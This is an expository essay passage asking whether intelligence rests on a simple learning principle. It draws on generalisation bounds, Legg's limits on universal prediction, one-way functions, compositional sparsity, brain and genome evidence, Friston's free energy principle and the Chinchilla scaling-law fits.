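Suppose a rule takes one million bits (125 kilobytes), there are 100 million examples, and δ is 0.01. Then K ln 2 is about 693,147 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Dividing their sum by 200 million and taking the square root gives about 0.06. A rule that gets 5% of the training examples wrong will therefore get at most about 11% of all cases wrong, with 99% confidence. For a rule of 100 million bits, the extra term would be 0.59, which makes the guarantee worthless for yes/no questions. The guarantee should fail here, because 100 million bits are enough to store the answer to every training example.

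The formula doesn't depend on how many parameters a network has, or on how many other rules it could have learned. Wilson uses this to answer a well-known puzzle. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks can memorise random labels, yet generalise well when trained on real ones. Older theories can't explain this because they penalise a network for being able to fit noise. The bound above can, because a network that has learned real labels compresses to a small file, unlike one that has memorised random labels. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this type to show that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object.

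The formula holds whatever the source of the data, but Wolpert argues that it doesn't get around the no-free-lunch theorems, because such guarantees describe the risk before anyone sees the data. They don't give the chance that a rule is wrong once it has turned out to fit. If the data were coin flips, a short rule would almost never fit a large sample, and if one did, it would still do no better than chance on new cases. To conclude that a short rule that fits is probably right, one has to assume that the world contains short rules. Wolpert likewise argues that attempts to refute his theorems with Kolmogorov complexity assume a preference for short programs from the start.

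He is right about the logic, but Goldblum and colleagues don't need to refute him, because their argument relies on the empirical finding that real data are compressible. That compressibility explains why one design can work for text, images and tables.

### The price of predicting every simple sequence

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that no short, computable program can learn to predict every sequence that follows a simple pattern. This holds even if the program has unlimited time, memory and data, and counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

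His proof starts from Putnam's sequence, in which each term is the opposite of the predictor's prediction. A program can generate this sequence using the predictor and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor that fails on it. For example, a 500-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 500 bits. So a predictor that can learn all sequences with a complexity of up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits.

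Legg also shows that such predictors exist and needn't be much longer than this minimum. About 1,020 bits, plus a fixed amount for the basic code, are enough to cover every sequence up to 1,000 bits. Most of those bits store the number of programs up to that length that produce output forever. No general method can calculate this number.

Beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians can't prove that a predictor is one of these, even if they have it in front of them. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, and then print that predictor. This program is short because it needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If it succeeded, it would be a short description of a predictor that has no short description, which is a contradiction. So for large enough n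 no such proof exists, although the predictors do. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent and sufficiently rich system of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 characters of text. He infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

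This rules out a short formula that provably learns everything simple, but it is less of an obstacle to a short learner that gains complexity from its data. A program that checks whether a sequence has begun to repeat takes very little code, yet it can learn a random block of a million bits that repeats forever, because the sequence supplies the million bits. Short training code likewise gains complexity from the text it processes. Legg's theorem still applies to the short learner, which must fail on some sequence about as simple as itself. But a network that has absorbed a lot of outside information can be complex enough to learn sequences that its training code alone could not.

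The sequences that require complex predictors are also very unusual. Legg proves that one short program can learn any sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. Any sequence this program can't learn is practically impossible to generate. But the program is far too slow to use. After 100 symbols, it runs every program of up to 100 bits, each for 2¹⁰¹ steps. For data that a real process could produce, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation the learner needs, not the length of its program.

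### Limits of computation

In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, there is another that is far faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The second program might take only the logarithm of the first one's running time, and a third could improve on the second by just as much.

Salamon and colleagues extend Blum's idea to physics, suggesting that the fastest known way to predict the outcome of some real processes may always be to let them run. They compare this to Stephen Wolfram's notion of computational irreducibility. The suggestion is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem, since Blum constructed his problems specially for the proof. A learner could also be vastly better than present ones without being able to predict every process in nature.

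The limit from cryptography is more troubling because it concerns functions that computers calculate all the time. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to use one-way functions to build functions whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks a secret key. Someone with a 128-bit key can calculate the output for any input almost instantly. Without the key, a learner could collect millions of inputs and outputs and still have no practical way to predict the output for a new input better than by guessing, unless it broke the cipher.

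Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* that this result holds for every efficient learning algorithm, regardless of how it represents what it learns. The result assumes that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but modern encryption relies on the same assumption.

The cipher also shows that simplicity isn't enough to make a problem learnable. Suppose the cipher and its key together take only 10,000 bits. Solomonoff's rule would then make at most 10,000 wrong guesses before it had learned the outputs. By the bound above, any 10,000-bit rule that fitted a million examples would almost certainly be accurate to within six percentage points. But finding the rule could mean trying 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Low complexity guarantees that a good rule exists and can be trusted once found,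 but not that anyone can find it. Children and neural networks do learn real tasks, so those tasks must have some further property that makes the search feasible.

### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several co-authors have proposed a candidate, compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if one can build it from a manageable number of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. Multiplying eight numbers is an example. The answer depends on all eight, but one can multiply four pairs, then two pairs of the results, and then the last two, so each of the seven steps involves only two numbers.

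This structure matters because of the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. According to a theorem that Danhofer and colleagues cite, a network with a single hidden layer needs on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ parameters to approximate such a function of d inputs with an error of at most ε. A deep network whose connections follow the function's structure needs only about d/ε². With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, the single-layer network needs roughly 100 million parameters and the deep network needs roughly 800, ignoring constant factors.

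The main theorem is that every efficiently computable function has this structure. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author, states a version for functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that doubling the number of digits multiplies the work by at most some fixed factor instead of squaring it. For any such function and any chosen precision, a polynomial-size circuit can compute the function using parts with at most three inputs each, and a polynomial-size deep network can approximate it to within 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of bits of output precision.

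The proof relies on the fact that a simple computer reads and changes only a few symbols at each step. One can therefore draw the whole calculation as a circuit, with a layer for each step and only a few wires into each part. Replacing each part with a tiny neural network that does the same job gives the deep network.

The theorem is sound, but it applies to too many functions to explain why real tasks are learnable. A cipher is efficiently computable and therefore compositionally sparse, yet nobody can learn it from examples. Danhofer and colleagues concede that sparsity is necessary for representing a function efficiently but not sufficient for learning it. Poggio and co-authors noted in an earlier review, *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), that a learner has to know which type of sparsity is present to exploit it.

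*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) objects that some ordinary physical problems lack the structure. Its example is a mass moving under the gravity of many others, whose path isn't produced by a few functions with a few inputs each. This objection works against the informal version of the idea but less well against the formal one, because the formal definition allows a great many steps and a simulation can add up the pull of one mass at a time over many short intervals. But if even this problem counts as sparse, we learn little about how easy a problem is by calling it sparse.

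One rival explanation is that real data lie close to a surface with few dimensions. For example, photographs of the same face differ mainly in angle, lighting and expression. Another is that the answer depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, which training first finds and then fits. Danhofer and colleagues discuss both and think the first may complement their own explanation.

Their most useful result is that a learner can learn any efficiently computable function if it gets training examples for each of the small functions that make up the larger one. A small function with three yes/no inputs, like the hidden rule at the start of this section, has only eight possible cases, so a learner that has seen all eight has nothing left to guess. A cipher is hard to learn because outsiders see only the inputs and the final outputs, not the intermediate steps.

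Human writing, by contrast, is full of intermediate steps, such as worked solutions, explanations and arguments. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why language models can reason, and why they do better when they write out a chain of thought before answering. They cite an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it arrived at Austin. This fits the theory, but it is one example. Under the theorem, whoever supplies the training data must also do the hardest part first, which is breaking the problem into steps.

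### Room for a principle

Danhofer and colleagues say they don't yet know which structures a learner can discover from examples alone, how many intermediate steps it needs to see, or whether ordinary training finds the small functions by itself. An efficient general method for finding useful intermediate steps in raw data would be a real discovery. It wouldn't work on ciphers, but it would still be useful because very few of the things people want to learn were designed to be unlearnable.

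The theorems therefore rule out a learning principle that works in every possible world, but they allow one that is matched to the regularities of this world. Wilson would say that we already have much of it in flexible networks with a bias towards simplicity. The cipher shows that this can't fully explain why learning succeeds, though it might be nearly all that an engineer needs. Wolpert observes that nobody has formalised the assumption about the world that justifies cross-validation, although hardly any scientist doubts the method. That assumption might be compact, or it might be a long list of separate facts about language, objects, people and so on. No theorem about all possible worlds can settle which, because the answer depends on what this world is like.

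## The brain as evidence for a simple learning algorithm

The human brain is the best evidence that a single learning system can cope with an enormous range of real problems. People learned farming, science and engineering with the same brain design, which evolved before any of these existed. The instructions for building that brain fit in the genome, which isn't very long. So a compact, general learner exists, and a computer could presumably run it too.

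In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a recent version of this argument. He points out that 8 billion people share roughly one brain design. If one of them wants to do industrial design, or to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, they can work out how without anyone first running a research project or breeding a new subspecies of human.

### How much a genome can hold

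The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 6 billion bits. The brain has on the order of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Just recording which neuron each connection leads to would take about 37 bits per connection, or 3.7 quadrillion bits in total, about 600,000 times the size of the genome. Since genes can't specify each connection individually, they must contain general rules for growing a brain and for changing its connections with experience.

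Nielsen tries to narrow this down by comparing people with chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that half of this difference affects the brain. That half holds about as much information as 25 million words of English, which is too much for one person to master but perhaps not for a large group of specialists.

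This estimate is very rough. Most of the differences between the genomes probably have no effect. Many are also in long stretches of DNA that only one species has, and a missing stretch of 10,000 letters counts as 10,000 differences although a few bits can describe it. On the other hand, complete ape genomes published in 2025 show that at least 12.5% of one ape's genome doesn't line up neatly with another's, so the raw count is higher than Nielsen thought. The comparison would also miss the important principles if chimpanzees share them. Nielsen guesses that they don't, but he concedes that the human brain could be a minor upgrade, since the two lineages split only about five million years ago.

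Leaving out DNA that does nothing also tightens the limit. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8.2% of the human genome. That would be roughly 60 megabytes for the entire body, including the brain.

Even so, a short description needn't contain a simple principle. Nielsen's own limit for a really short program was a thousand lines of code. At 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, that is 320,000 bits, so 125 million bits could hold about 390 such programs, each doing something different. The genome's size rules out a brain that inherits all its knowledge, but the inherited part could still be one idea or several hundred.

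A programmer might also have to write more than the genome's length suggests. As with Solomonoff's rule, the length of a description depends on the machine that reads it. DNA works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry supplies a lot of machinery that a computer lacks. But many genes keep cells alive or fight infections, and a programmer could ignore those.

Existing AI systems also pass the genome test. One commenter on Byrnes's post writes that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, although developing it took many years of research. The argument therefore proves that compact learners exist, which hardly anyone now disputes. To support the conjecture, the brain must be evidence of a learner that is better than present ones and different from them.

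### One circuit throughout the cortex

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain and is central to perception, language and planning. In the 1950s, the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the cortex of cats and found that vertically stacked cells responded to the same kind of touch. He called each stack a column. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that columns all over the cortex perform the same basic operation. On this view, visual cortex differs from auditory cortex mainly because it receives signals from the eyes.

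If Mountcastle was right, anyone who understood one column would understand the rest. In *The Cerebral Cortex*, Sharkey reasons that because the circuits are so similar, the computation that builds representations of objects in visual areas probably also explains harder-to-interpret areas, such as those for decision-making. He describes prediction as the most widely accepted candidate for that computation.

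The best-known experiments on this question come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which published two papers on "rewired" ferrets in April 2000. Ferrets are born with very immature brains, so surgery can still redirect their growing nerves. The researchers cut off the sound signals that normally reach the auditory thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and removed some of the usual targets of the nerves from the eye. Those nerves then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to auditory cortex.

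Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur studied how auditory cortex handled these signals. In normal visual cortex, neighbouring cells form groups that respond best to edges at the same angle, and these groups form an orderly map of all the angles. The rewired auditory cortex also developed such groups, and its cells were about as sharply tuned as those in visual cortex, but its map was less orderly.

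In the other paper, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the ferrets experienced these signals as light or as sound. They rewired only one side of the brain and used the normal side to train the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. When they then showed lights that only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for light. The ferrets could also distinguish stripes of different widths through this pathway, but less finely than with normal vision.

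These results are good evidence that a cortical area's inputs determine much of what it does. They are weaker evidence for a single algorithm behind all thought, because seeing and hearing are fairly similar tasks that both require finding patterns in a stream of sensory signals. Nielsen notes that the tests also measured only very crude aspects of vision. The disorderly map might be a side effect of surgery or reflect some inborn difference between the two areas.

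In 2011, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that in people blind from birth, parts of the visual cortex respond to spoken language, a very different task from seeing. But in 2023, Tamar Makin and John Krakauer re-examined ten classic studies of reorganised brains and argued that areas in such cases strengthen abilities they already had instead of acquiring new ones. If so, the cortex is less flexible than it seems. Still, an area with a latent ability for both sight and language would need fairly general circuitry.

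Anatomists have found that areas of the cortex share a common plan, with local variations. In 1980, A. J. Rockel, R. W. Hiorns and T. P. S. Powell counted the neurons in narrow strips through the cortex of several mammals. They found almost the same number everywhere except in the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many. Later counts have found more variation. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues classified the cells in eight areas of human cortex by their gene activity. The same 24 broad classes appeared in all eight areas, but the proportions of some varied substantially, and primary visual cortex had specialised cells of its own. Cell counts alone can't show whether these variations are different settings of one algorithm or signs of different algorithms.

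### Specialised regions and inborn skills

Adult brains are highly specialised, in much the same way from person to person. Damage to one region can leave someone unable to recognise faces. Nielsen also lists behaviours found in all human cultures, such as music, dance, pronouns and swear words. Evolutionary psychologists take such facts as evidence that many abilities are built in.

Learning could also produce a consistent layout if the same signals always arrive in the same places. Reading is the clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a region for it. Yet people who learn to read develop an area that specialises in written words, in nearly the same place in nearly everyone.

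The evidence on faces is mixed. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face did not develop the usual face-selective patches of cortex. But in 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that people blind from birth had a face-selective region in about the usual place, which responded when they felt model faces with their hands. Experience seems to be necessary for face areas, but something inherited probably influences where they form.

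Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour is innate rather than the result of clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and foals can walk within hours of birth. Zador thinks of evolution as a slow learning process that has tested brains for hundreds of millions of years, and of an animal's own learning as a short final stage. The genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain, so evolution has to compress its results into a limited set of wiring rules. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

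In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one, compressing the larger network by several orders of magnitude. Before any training of its own, the larger network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one. A short description can therefore contain finished skills as well as a method for learning new ones. This weakens the inference from a small genome to a general learning algorithm, because some of the abilities the genome produces might be built in rather than learned.

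Beren Millidge (2022), in *How to evolve a brain*, describes a way to combine inherited skills with a general learner. Millidge has a background in neuroscience and AI, and calls his account "mostly pure speculation". It begins with a worm that has a few hardwired reflexes. Once its descendants evolve eyes, they need new circuits to detect visual features, but the old reflexes aren't wired to respond to those features. A simple learning rule solves this by linking each feature to whichever reflex tends to follow it. An animal can then flee when it hears a rustle, before the predator appears.

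Such an animal still can't do better than its reflexes. In Millidge's account, the next addition is a reward system that scores actions by the state of the body, such as whether the animal is fed or injured. The cortex, which comes last, starts out with random connections and can learn almost any pattern. If this is roughly right, the brain does have a general learning algorithm, but it depends on older systems to determine what is worth learning.

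### Brain size, octopuses and crows

Salamon and colleagues used the link between brain size and intelligence as evidence for a simple learning algorithm. Millidge's *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) adds that in most mammals, neurons become larger and sparser as the brain grows, so extra volume brings diminishing returns. Primates avoid this because their neuron density stays roughly constant. The human brain is roughly what we would expect of a primate brain its size, which suggests that our ancestors didn't need a new kind of circuit to become human.

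This also helps explain why elephants, with brains about three times as large as ours, aren't more intelligent than we are. An elephant has only about 6 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with about 16 billion in ours. But the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion, according to a count published in 2014. Perhaps whales use those neurons for tasks that people don't notice, but the number of neurons in the cortex alone doesn't determine whether a species can do science.

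Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans resembled a flatworm. Salamon and colleagues infer that such learning is relatively easy to evolve from that starting point. They don't extend this inference to the evolution of nervous systems, which may have required an extremely unlikely coincidence. We would find such a coincidence in our own past however rare it was, because only planets where it happened would have observers.

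Crows rival apes on many tests even though they lack a six-layered cortex. Work published in 2025 by Fernando García-Moreno's group indicates that birds and mammals build similar sensory circuits from cells that develop in different places and at different times, so the two groups apparently evolved these circuits independently. One explanation is that a general principle of learning works in many kinds of tissue. But several different methods may also work well enough, and each lineage may have evolved its own.

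Salamon and colleagues also mention a pattern that counts against a single general ability. People are excellent at seeing and navigating but struggle with long mental arithmetic. They often handle abstract ideas by borrowing an older skill, for example by picturing a quantity as a length. This suggests that specialised abilities evolve more easily than general ones, and that enough of them together can imitate general intelligence.

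### What culture adds

No single brain invented farming or science, although both count as the brain's achievements in the existence argument. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its achievements mainly to knowledge that accumulates over generations. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition of 1861, whose leaders starved in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a plant that Aboriginal people also ate, but didn't know how to prepare it so that it would nourish them.

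In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, such as those involving space and quantity, but much better on social problems, including learning a solution by watching someone else. However, children that young have barely begun to use their brains, so the result may understate the advantage in general reasoning that humans develop later.

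Accumulated knowledge includes both general ideas and particular tricks. Salamon and colleagues cite the scientific method and market economics as simple innovations that made communities much more capable, and potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals as specialized ones.

Byrnes would reply that people create culture as well as absorb it. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not been exposed to a full language created a new sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same. In 2017, however, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simulated agents that had to cooperate, and the agents developed a code that combined symbols to refer to actions and places, though it was far simpler than a human language.

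The role of culture weakens the claim that the brain's algorithm alone explains science, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that a better algorithm would be powerful. A machine could start with all human writing, so it wouldn't have to rediscover skills such as farming.

### Recent theories of how the cortex learns

Several recent theories still treat the cortex as running one learning algorithm. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, Randall O'Reilly (2026) argues that a satisfactory theory must describe an algorithm that approximates a general one able to scale to human-level intelligence, show that known circuits can run it, and explain the chemistry of each step. He claims that only his framework currently meets all three criteria. In it, activity in loops between the cortex and the thalamus represents a prediction and then, a moment later, the actual outcome. The change in a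 neuron's activity between those two moments is the error, and the neuron's connections adjust to reduce it.

A 2025 model from the University of Oxford, by Kevin Nejad, Rui Ponte Costa and colleagues, assigns different parts of this work to different layers. In the model, the upper layers combine recent input with context from elsewhere to predict what will arrive next. A deeper layer receives the actual input, so the circuit can learn from the mismatch between the two. The model reproduces some patterns of activity seen in mice. Costa suggests that the layered cortex may be purpose-built for self-supervised learning, in which a system, such as a language model, learns by predicting parts of its own data.

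Neither theory has been confirmed. O'Reilly's title is bold for a preprint that judges rival theories by criteria he chose himself, and the Oxford group presents its model as a source of predictions for future experiments. Both theories support the idea of a single cortical algorithm, but the algorithm they describe is closely related to methods that engineers already use. If either is correct, the cortex may use a compact principle that researchers have already discovered.

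In *How deep is the brain?* (2023), Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru question whether the cortex is the right place to look for a simple learning algorithm. Most theories inspired by deep learning treat the cortex as a hierarchy, in which each area passes its results up to the next. But every cortical area, high or low, also exchanges signals directly with regions below the cortex. Suzuki and colleagues therefore find the focus on cortical hierarchies "highly questionable". A theory of the cortex alone might describe only part of these circuits.

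### A "simple(ish) core of intelligence"

Byrnes thinks the algorithm is still undiscovered. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each, and regards it as the main reason for human intelligence. There are dozens of theories of what the layers do, but they disagree, and the simulations based on them are toy models of no practical use. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory would let somebody build a simulation that could see, speak, invent new sciences and run companies. Nobody has done this, so he concludes that the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is still missing from language models. He expects its discovery to cause a very sudden jump in AI.

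His test may be too strict. A theory could be correct and still produce a weak simulation if the computer running it were too small, or if the simulation lacked a body, a childhood and the right rewards. Neural networks were also unimpressive for decades before they had enough data and computing power. Poor simulations are therefore only moderate evidence that all existing theories are wrong.

Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the core, given how valuable it would be. He concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, but he gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that carries a million-dollar prize. Its proof might be short and elegant but still very hard to find. The comparison shows that researchers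 could have missed a simple core, but it doesn't show that there is one to find.

One of the best objections in the comments on his post is that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate innovations that were each useful on their own. This is because evolution keeps a change only if it helps, or at least does little harm, when it appears. The commenter suggests 20 innovations as an illustration and says the genome certainly has room for them. If so, researchers might find a few, build a somewhat better AI, and need years to find the rest.

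Another commenter answers that the order of discovery matters. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copied a modern one part by part might not get it to run until the last part was in place. Reverse-engineering the brain could be similar. Byrnes himself replies that an AI based on the brain would do nothing impressive until it was almost complete, because language models can already do all the easier things. This is possible, but it depends on how useful the partial versions would be, which we can't infer from the genome.

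Millidge's work suggests that less is missing than Byrnes believes. A commenter quotes him as writing that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". His essay on scale helps explain why someone might think so. The human cortex has around 16 trillion connections, based on 16 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Millidge estimates that the main language areas account for 400 to 700 billion of them. Google's 2022 language model PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, seemed to him very roughly comparable to people at language.

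The same comparison favours machines even more in hearing. Millidge estimates that auditory cortex has 700 billion to a trillion connections, but the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribed speech almost as well as people, has 1.55 billion parameters. If the brain had a far better algorithm, one might expect it to need fewer connections than a machine for the same job.

These figures are crude, as Millidge says, and could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He treats one connection as equal to one parameter, and auditory cortex does much more than transcribe speech. The comparison also covers only the size of the finished system, not how quickly it learns, and he thinks the brain probably learns more from each example. He sees no fundamental obstacle to human-level AI but expects it to need methods that learn from less data. He also calls it a "huge open question"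 how the brain works out which connections to change after a mistake. His view is therefore compatible with a better learning rule, but not with the idea that present systems have missed nearly everything.

The missing part might also lie outside the cortex. Adam Marblestone, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the brain has a learning subsystem, the cortex, which builds models of the world, and a steering subsystem, made up of older regions beneath it, which supplies inborn rewards and other training signals. Evolution may have produced many such signals, each suited to a particular skill or stage of life, whereas a language model at first learns only to predict text. These signals could explain why a child learns useful things so readily, even if the cortex and a neural network learn in similar ways.

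Byrnes accepts that these systems matter to people but doubts that adding them would transform language models. He argues that AI researchers already know about rewards, feedback loops and the other general mechanisms, and use them where they help. He may be right about the mechanisms, but researchers haven't identified most of the particular signals that guide a child. If those signals are the missing part, the discovery would be a long list of biological details. It might be very valuable to AI developers, but it wouldn't be a simple general principle.

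### The free energy principle

The best-known proposal for a law of brain function is the free energy principle of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. According to this principle, a brain acts to minimise a quantity called variational free energy. The quantity compares what the brain believes about the causes of its observations with a model of how those causes produce observations:

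$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

Here o is the observation, s is its hidden cause, p is the model and q is the current belief about the cause. The first term measures how far that belief is from the best conclusion the model allows, and it is zero when they match. The second term is the surprise, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability.

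Suppose somebody wakes up to a wet street. Their model gives a 30% chance of rain overnight, and a 90% chance of a wet street if it rained and 10% if it didn't. The overall chance of a wet street is therefore 34%, so the surprise is about 1.08. If they still put the chance that it rained at 30%, the free energy is about 1.64. If they raise it to 79%, as Bayes' rule requires, the free energy falls to 1.08, the lowest value possible with this model and observation.

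A brain can also reduce its free energy by learning a better model, or by acting so that its future observations match its expectations. For example, a person who expects to be warm can make the expectation true by putting on a coat. Friston calls the use of both perception and action to reduce free energy active inference.

Critics object that the principle seems to imply that people should sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston and his colleagues answer that people expect to eat, move about and meet others, so a dark room would soon surprise them. This answers the objection, but if a theorist can put any goal into the model as an expectation, the principle can accommodate almost any behaviour after the fact. Friston has accepted that nobody can falsify it, and compares it to the principle of stationary action in physics. Scientists can test only specific theories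 built on it, such as the theory that cortical circuits send prediction errors from one area to the next.

The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring. Like stationary action, which becomes informative once a physicist specifies the system, free energy becomes informative once somebody specifies the model, but choosing the model is then most of the hard work. The mathematics is also less general than it first appears. In 2022, Miguel Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues found that, in simple linear systems, some of the conditions behind the principle hold only within a very narrow range of settings.

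Engineers already minimise the same free energy when they train variational autoencoders, a common type of neural network introduced in 2013. Free energy can also be interpreted as the length of a compressed message, which connects it to the compression methods discussed earlier. So even if the brain does minimise free energy, AI developers would still need to learn which model it uses and how it does the calculation.

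The company VERSES, where Friston is chief scientist, has tried to supply such a design. Its AXIOM system (2025) learns to play simple video games using active inference, without backpropagation. AXIOM divides each image into objects and assumes that they move in straight lines until something, such as a collision, changes their motion. It adds a new component to its model when an observation doesn't fit, and later merges redundant components.

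VERSES tested AXIOM against DreamerV3, which learns by simulating the results of its actions, and BBF, which was designed to learn Atari games from little experience. The test used ten small games that VERSES had designed itself, and each system got only 10,000 steps of play per game. AXIOM's average reward roughly matched or exceeded the others' in every game, and it often came close to its final score within 5,000 steps. VERSES reported scores up to 60% higher than DreamerV3's. AXIOM's model had roughly a million parameters, while the version of DreamerV3 used in the test had about 420 million.

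These results are impressive, but the games suit AXIOM unusually well. They contain a few simple objects that move and collide, and AXIOM has assumptions about such objects built in. Competing systems had to learn this structure from the pixels. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand, and they leave more complex games such as Atari and Minecraft to future work. AXIOM's advantage therefore probably comes more from a well-chosen inductive bias than from free energy.

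## Quantitative laws of neural network training

Neural networks are far easier to measure than brains. Researchers can record every connection strength at every step of training and repeat an experiment as often as their budget allows. They have used these measurements to find several simple quantitative laws. The best known are the scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute. If knowing a law of learning helps engineers build better learners, the benefit should be visible in neural networks.

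Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the standard formula for language models:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment). It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of the model's parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable.

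The second and third terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data, respectively. A and B scale these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and dataset grow. The sum of the two terms is the reducible loss. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size means halving its data.

### Fitting the formula

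In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws. For a tenfold increase in compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times more data. Developers trained most of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, almost regardless of model size.

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They attributed much of the disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers normally reduce it towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's group used one learning-rate schedule for all runs and measured some losses partway through training, before the rate had fallen. This made short runs look worse than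 they were, which distorted the estimate of how much data a larger compute budget needs.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula above to all the results. All three methods showed that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate, but the fitted formula gave smaller optimal models than the other two methods did.

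Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, found out why. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their fit gave different constants. ("Chinchilla" is the model that DeepMind trained to test its advice.)

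| | E | A | B | α | β | Best number of tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 | about 20 |

DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Rounding added further error, since writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original margins of error were also too narrow. They would have required some 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500. The practical advice still held because Chinchilla itself used 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

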